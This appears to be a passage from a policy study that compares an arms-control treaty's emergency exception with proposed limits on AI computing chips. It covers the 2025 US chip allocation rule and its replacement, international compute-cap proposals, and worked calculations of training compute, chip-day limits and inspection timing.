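AI companies train and run large models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips called accelerators. In recent years governments and researchers have proposed limits on how many of these chips a country may have, or on how much computing anyone may do with them. Like the ceilings on tanks, such limits could stop a state from doing something it considers urgent. Article VII addressed this problem with an exception that set exact amounts but no end date, and only part of this design suits computing.

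### The American chip allocations of 2025

The closest parallel to a territorial ceiling was the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies in 18 allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Norway, could generally obtain the most advanced chips without a licence. The Bureau would normally refuse licences for countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Most other countries, including Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, received a fixed allocation for 2025 to 2027.

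Each country's allocation was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country could have imported about 50,000 of them. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. Chips that broke down, moved elsewhere or were resold no longer counted towards the allocation.

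There were several ways to get more chips into a country:

| Route | Largest amount | Effect on the country's allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Security assurances from the country's government | 1.58 billion TPP | Up to doubled it |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year | None |
| Chips for manufacturing or storage | No fixed amount | None |
| Companies with "national" approval | 633 million TPP per company in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | None |
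| American or allied companies with "universal" approval | 7 percent of the company's computing power | None |

None of these routes required an emergency, and the Bureau's explanation of the chip limits describes no emergency exception. Such an exception was probably less necessary because a single government ran the system. The Bureau planned to review the allocations every year and could amend its own rule, whereas a CFE state needed other states' cooperation to raise its ceiling.

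The American routes could be combined, as could NATO's proposals of 1998. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that company allocations were separate from country allocations. With a doubled allocation and three nationally approved companies, Poland could have had 16.8 billion TPP in 2027, about 21 times its basic allocation. The country allocation therefore mainly limited chips whose owners had not passed an American security review, rather than all the chips in Poland.

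### Rescission and replacement

The allocations never became binding. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule formally removed most of the old one 18 months later, on 19 November 2026.

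The new rule focuses more on who uses the chips. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips had been able to rent them in a third country, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the new rule materially narrows that position. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

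Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold covers the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting work between buildings. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain American-owned customers.

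The changes that Morrison Foerster lists include a transitional period, but no new set of country allocations and no emergency exception. Data centres that already provided that much computing to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. This period is more like the dated allowance that Russia received in 1996 than like Article VII, because everyone knows in advance when it ends.

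### Proposals for a treaty

Several researchers have proposed international limits, usually on the computing used to train a single model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium that borrows principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would use licences, supply-chain controls and hardware restrictions to prevent training above a threshold.

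The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring.

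Their draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 percent of that speed, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A prohibited training run in an unmonitored cluster would therefore be very slow.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year agreement to limit training, from which a state could withdraw in "extraordinary circumstances" on four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. Finke is mainly concerned that a country outside the agreement might suddenly catch up, and wants the members to have time to stay ahead.

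A state that used this clause would leave the agreement altogether. Neither Finke's recommendations nor the main text of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal includes a right to exceed a limit temporarily. The institute's text does allow the parties to change the thresholds later, and it exempts safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

Finke surveys the exit clauses of earlier arms control and environmental agreements but does not cover the CFE Treaty, so the comparisons with Article VII that follow are inferences from the article's text and history. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows only that a mechanism is politically feasible, not that it will be effective. Article VII does not show even political feasibility, because governments signed the Adapted Agreement but never brought it into force.

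### Ten thousand extra chips

Suppose a treaty limits a region to 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100. A country with a doubled allocation could have had roughly that many accelerators under the Diffusion Rule. The region is at its cap when its government declares an emergency and adds 10,000 more. Chips rarely run at full speed, so assume these reach 40 percent of it.

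Together, the extra chips perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If the treaty copied the CFE timetable for basic deployments, the first inspection could take place on day 30. By then, after 2,592,000 seconds, the extra chips would have performed about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and imposes additional duties on its developer. The extra chips alone would pass that threshold about a day before the inspectors could arrive. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which the extra chips would take 289 days to reach.

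The next table applies other dates from the CFE timetable to the same 10,000 chips:

| Days since the excess began | Point in the CFE timetable | Operations by the extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | First inspection of a long exercise | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 27 | First inspection of an exceptional deployment | 9.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 | First inspection of a basic deployment | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 | Second inspection of a basic deployment | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
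| 365 | Deployment can continue | 1.26 × 10²⁶ |

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The extra chips could have completed two training runs of that size before the first inspection.

The excess may be less important than these figures make it seem. The region's ordinary 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in less than three days without exceeding the cap. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on the whole cluster would take 28.9 days at the cap and 26.3 days with the extra chips. A cap on the number of chips slows the training of a large model but does not prevent it. The exception is most dangerous if inspectors monitor the ordinary chips closely but do not monitor the extra ones for a month.

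### A fixed number or a percentage

The case for a fixed number of extra tanks also applies to chips, because the computing needed to train a dangerous model does not depend on the size of the country. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the world's stock.

A percentage allowance would give the biggest increase to the states that already had the most computing power. At 10 percent, a region with a cap of 100,000 chips could add 10,000, while one with a cap of a million could add 100,000, enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in less than three days.

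Under the Diffusion Rule's limit for universally approved companies, a company with a million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in a single capped country, more than that country's basic allocation of about 50,000.

However, an allowance set as a number of chips would go out of date much faster than one set as a number of tanks, because newer chips are faster. An allowance in operations per second would work better, but it too would become more generous over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same allowance would be equivalent to one 27 times as large at the start. Negotiators of a computing treaty would therefore have to reduce the allowance regularly, whereas the CFE negotiators could reuse figures from 1990 in 1999.

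### Several regions at once

Russia objected that neighbouring states could all use their CFE allowances at the same time. States would not have to be neighbours to combine their computing allowances. If ten regions each added 10,000 chips, the 100,000 extra chips would equal one region's cap and could together perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

Ten separate clusters are less useful for training one model than a single cluster of the same total size, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data during training. But operators can link data centres, and the American rule of November 2026 already adds linked ones together. A treaty could do the same for emergency excesses and count ten connected clusters as one.

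Another solution would be a shared allowance like the one each bloc had in the flank zone under the 1990 CFE Treaty. If ten regions shared an allowance of 30,000 chips and none could use more than a third of it, three regions could each add 10,000 and the others would have to wait. This would limit the total, but others might already have used the allowance when the region with the most serious emergency needed it.

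### What would count as an emergency

Article VII let each state judge what counted as an emergency. That would be riskier in a treaty on AI, because one of the most likely emergencies is another country's progress in AI. In Finke's main scenario, a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit. The members would then want to train more powerful models themselves, which is what the agreement was meant to restrain. One member could also treat another's increase as an emergency that justifies its own.

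Finke rates withdrawal for extraordinary events as good for national sovereignty but poor at reflecting the real level of risk and at letting others verify that the condition has been met. Such clauses can lead to disputes. North Korea invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause in 2003, citing American policy among its reasons, and the United States and others still do not recognise the withdrawal.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is in Finke's survey, takes almost the opposite approach to emergencies. A state in an armed conflict cannot complete its withdrawal from the treaty until the conflict is over. The same reasoning would apply to AI, since a government at war has the strongest motive to build a dangerous system and the least time to make it safe. But governments that expect to need AI in a war are unlikely to accept such a rule, and no state with nuclear weapons has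 joined the treaty.

A more practical option would be to define the exception by what the chips may be used for. During an epidemic or a large cyberattack, a government might need to do much more inference (running existing models) without training new ones. The treaty could permit extra chips for inference only. Scher and colleagues already propose that inspectors begin by determining whether a chip is being used for training or inference.

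An inference exception would work only while existing models were safe to run in large numbers. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training. The same would apply to a model that could automate much of AI research, since more chips would let it find better algorithms faster. The exception would therefore have to exclude some models or uses, and inspectors would need to know which model was running.

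### The missing end date

Emergencies that require computing are as unpredictable in length as military crises, but leaving out an end date would be a more serious problem for computing, because extra chips that stay for a second month double the total computing they have done, while a brigade that stays as long still has roughly the same number of tanks.

A treaty could end the exception automatically after, say, 30 days and require the other parties' consent to extend it. Finke considers a similar arrangement for a whole agreement, with a fixed term and a vote on renewal, and rates it highly for precedent and ease of verification. Finke also warns that developers would spend the term preparing for larger training runs and would lobby governments as it neared its end.

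The incentives would be better if the exception expired but the agreement did not, because the limits would then return by default instead of disappearing. The owners of the extra chips would still lobby for an extension, and a government that considered the emergency unfinished might keep the chips running. But that government would be openly in breach, whereas a host that prolonged a deployment under Article VII would not have been.

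### Hosts, owners and users

A CFE deployment involves a host and a sender, but a data centre can involve more parties. One company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may operate them for customers in other countries. The Diffusion Rule required approval for both the owner of the chips and any separate operator, and applicants had to identify the other companies involved.

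For this reason, the host's consent would reveal little about who was using the extra computing power. If the region in the example rented its 10,000 extra chips to a company in a country that had reached its own cap, the chips would count toward the region's limit, but the other country would gain the computing power. When a Polish government hosted allied tanks, by contrast, the military capability was in Poland too. A treaty that limited chips by territory would therefore need a second limit for users, perhaps based on the location of the customer's headquarters and parent company, as in the new American rule.

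Consent might be easier to enforce for a data centre, though. Moldova could not make Russian soldiers leave, but a government that controls the site can cut off the electricity. Finke also describes proposals under which the parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could stop its use by withholding them. Either method could halt further work but could not recover a model that the customer had already copied to another country.

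Remote access also makes the exception less necessary. Allied tanks have to be in or near Poland to defend it, but a government that needs more computing for a month can rent it from a region still below its cap, which leaves the world's total unchanged. The treaty could require a state to look for such capacity before exceeding its own limit, just as NATO promised to use its headroom first.

Some governments would have good reasons not to rely on computing abroad. Their data might be secret, the foreign supplier might cut them off, or a war might damage the cables. A state therefore has the strongest case for extra chips on its own territory in an emergency when it cannot trust or reach chips elsewhere.

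### Why inspectors would have to come earlier

When a foreign brigade goes home, its tanks no longer threaten the host's neighbours from that territory, but a model trained on extra chips still exists after the chips are switched off or removed. Its weights, the numerical values it learned in training, are stored in computer files. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2025 that people can copy and transfer model weights with basic computer technology, and that it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading after even one leak.

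An agreement could require the region to delete the model after the emergency, but inspectors could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Supervision during training would therefore be much more useful than penalties afterward.

The CFE timetable is poorly suited to computing clusters. On day 30, inspectors could count the chips, but they would have to rely on records that a dishonest operator could have altered to find out what the chips had done in the previous month. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips, at least until reliable monitoring technology is available. For an emergency excess, this would mean having inspectors in place before anyone switched on the extra chips.

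Governments should also be able to give earlier notice than they could for tanks, because ten thousand chips need a building, electricity and cooling, and take time to deliver and install. Under the Diffusion Rule, universally approved companies had to notify the Bureau 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre. That would be far too slow in an emergency, but a government could report the extra chips when it ordered them, and inspectors could travel during installation.

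Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information, and a government responding to a cyberattack might not want foreign inspectors in the data centre it was using. A similar concern probably explains the delay before inspections in the CFE timetable, but delaying inspections of a computing cluster would leave it unchecked during the period when an undeclared training run could do the most harm.

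### Limiting chip-days

A chip-day is one chip running for one day. A limit on chip-days would fit the problem better than a limit on chips present, because it would account for both the size and duration of an excess.

In the example, 100,000 chips running all year use 36.5 million chip-days. The 10,000 extra chips use 300,000 chip-days in 30 days, or 0.8 percent of the annual total. If the treaty set an annual limit of 36.5 million chip-days, the region could offset the extra use by switching off 10,000 chips for another 30 days, or all its ordinary chips for three days. It could choose between a large, short increase and a smaller, longer one, and the parties would not have to agree on what "temporary" meant.

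An annual limit could not fully replace the cap on chips. A region with 1.2 million chips could use a whole year's chip-days in a single month and train a very large model quickly, so the treaty would also need a maximum for any one day. It should measure the annual total over any 12 consecutive months, to avoid the calendar-year loophole in Russia's 2009 draft on troop deployments.

The main obstacle is measuring chip use, because inspectors can count the chips in a building but need a continuous record to know how much each one has run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technologies that are not yet reliable enough for this purpose, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

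A simpler method would be to assume that every installed chip ran all day. Inspectors would then need only the dates on which chips arrived and left, and seals on any chips the region claimed to have switched off. This would overstate the computing done by idle chips, but a government could gain nothing by underreporting their use. The treaty would also have to give newer chips more weight, since each can do more computing in a day.

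### The case for and against an exception

The best argument for an exception is that without one, states might refuse to join, or join and then openly break the limits. NATO would accept territorial ceilings only with such an exception, and Russia broke its flank limits during both Chechen wars. With a workable exception, a government in an emergency has a reason to report what it is doing and admit inspectors.

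In a related argument about withdrawal, Finke says that states become more likely to violate an agreement if it leaves them too little control over their own decisions, especially when the other parties can't physically stop them. A temporary exception would preserve some of that control and weaken the agreement less than withdrawal would. A state that added 10,000 chips under an exception would still have to keep the other 100,000 within the rules, whereas a state that withdrew on four months' notice would then be free of every limit.

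But a single misuse could do permanent harm. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right about the danger, it makes little sense to relax the limits in an emergency, when governments are under the most pressure to take risks. Finke would also omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI.

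An exception could also lead to a higher limit, as Russia's long excess of ACVs did. A region that had paid for 10,000 extra chips would have a similar interest in keeping them, and its government could argue that the cap was out of date. Automatic expiry would help only if the other parties were willing to enforce it.

The choice depends largely on the purpose of the cap. The CFE ceilings were meant to prevent large concentrations of force, and a modest, visible excess did not defeat that purpose. The Diffusion Rule had a partly similar aim, since its allocations for nationally approved companies were meant to keep their clusters about a year behind the largest ones. Under such a cap, 10 percent more chips for a month would make little difference, and an exception would probably be worthwhile if it kept an important state in the agreement.

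A cap meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model leaves much less room for temporary exceptions. Under the prohibition Scher and colleagues propose, the extra chips in the example could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations on the third day. An exception for training would defeat such an agreement, but one for inference might be acceptable if inspectors were present from the start and the models were safe to run.
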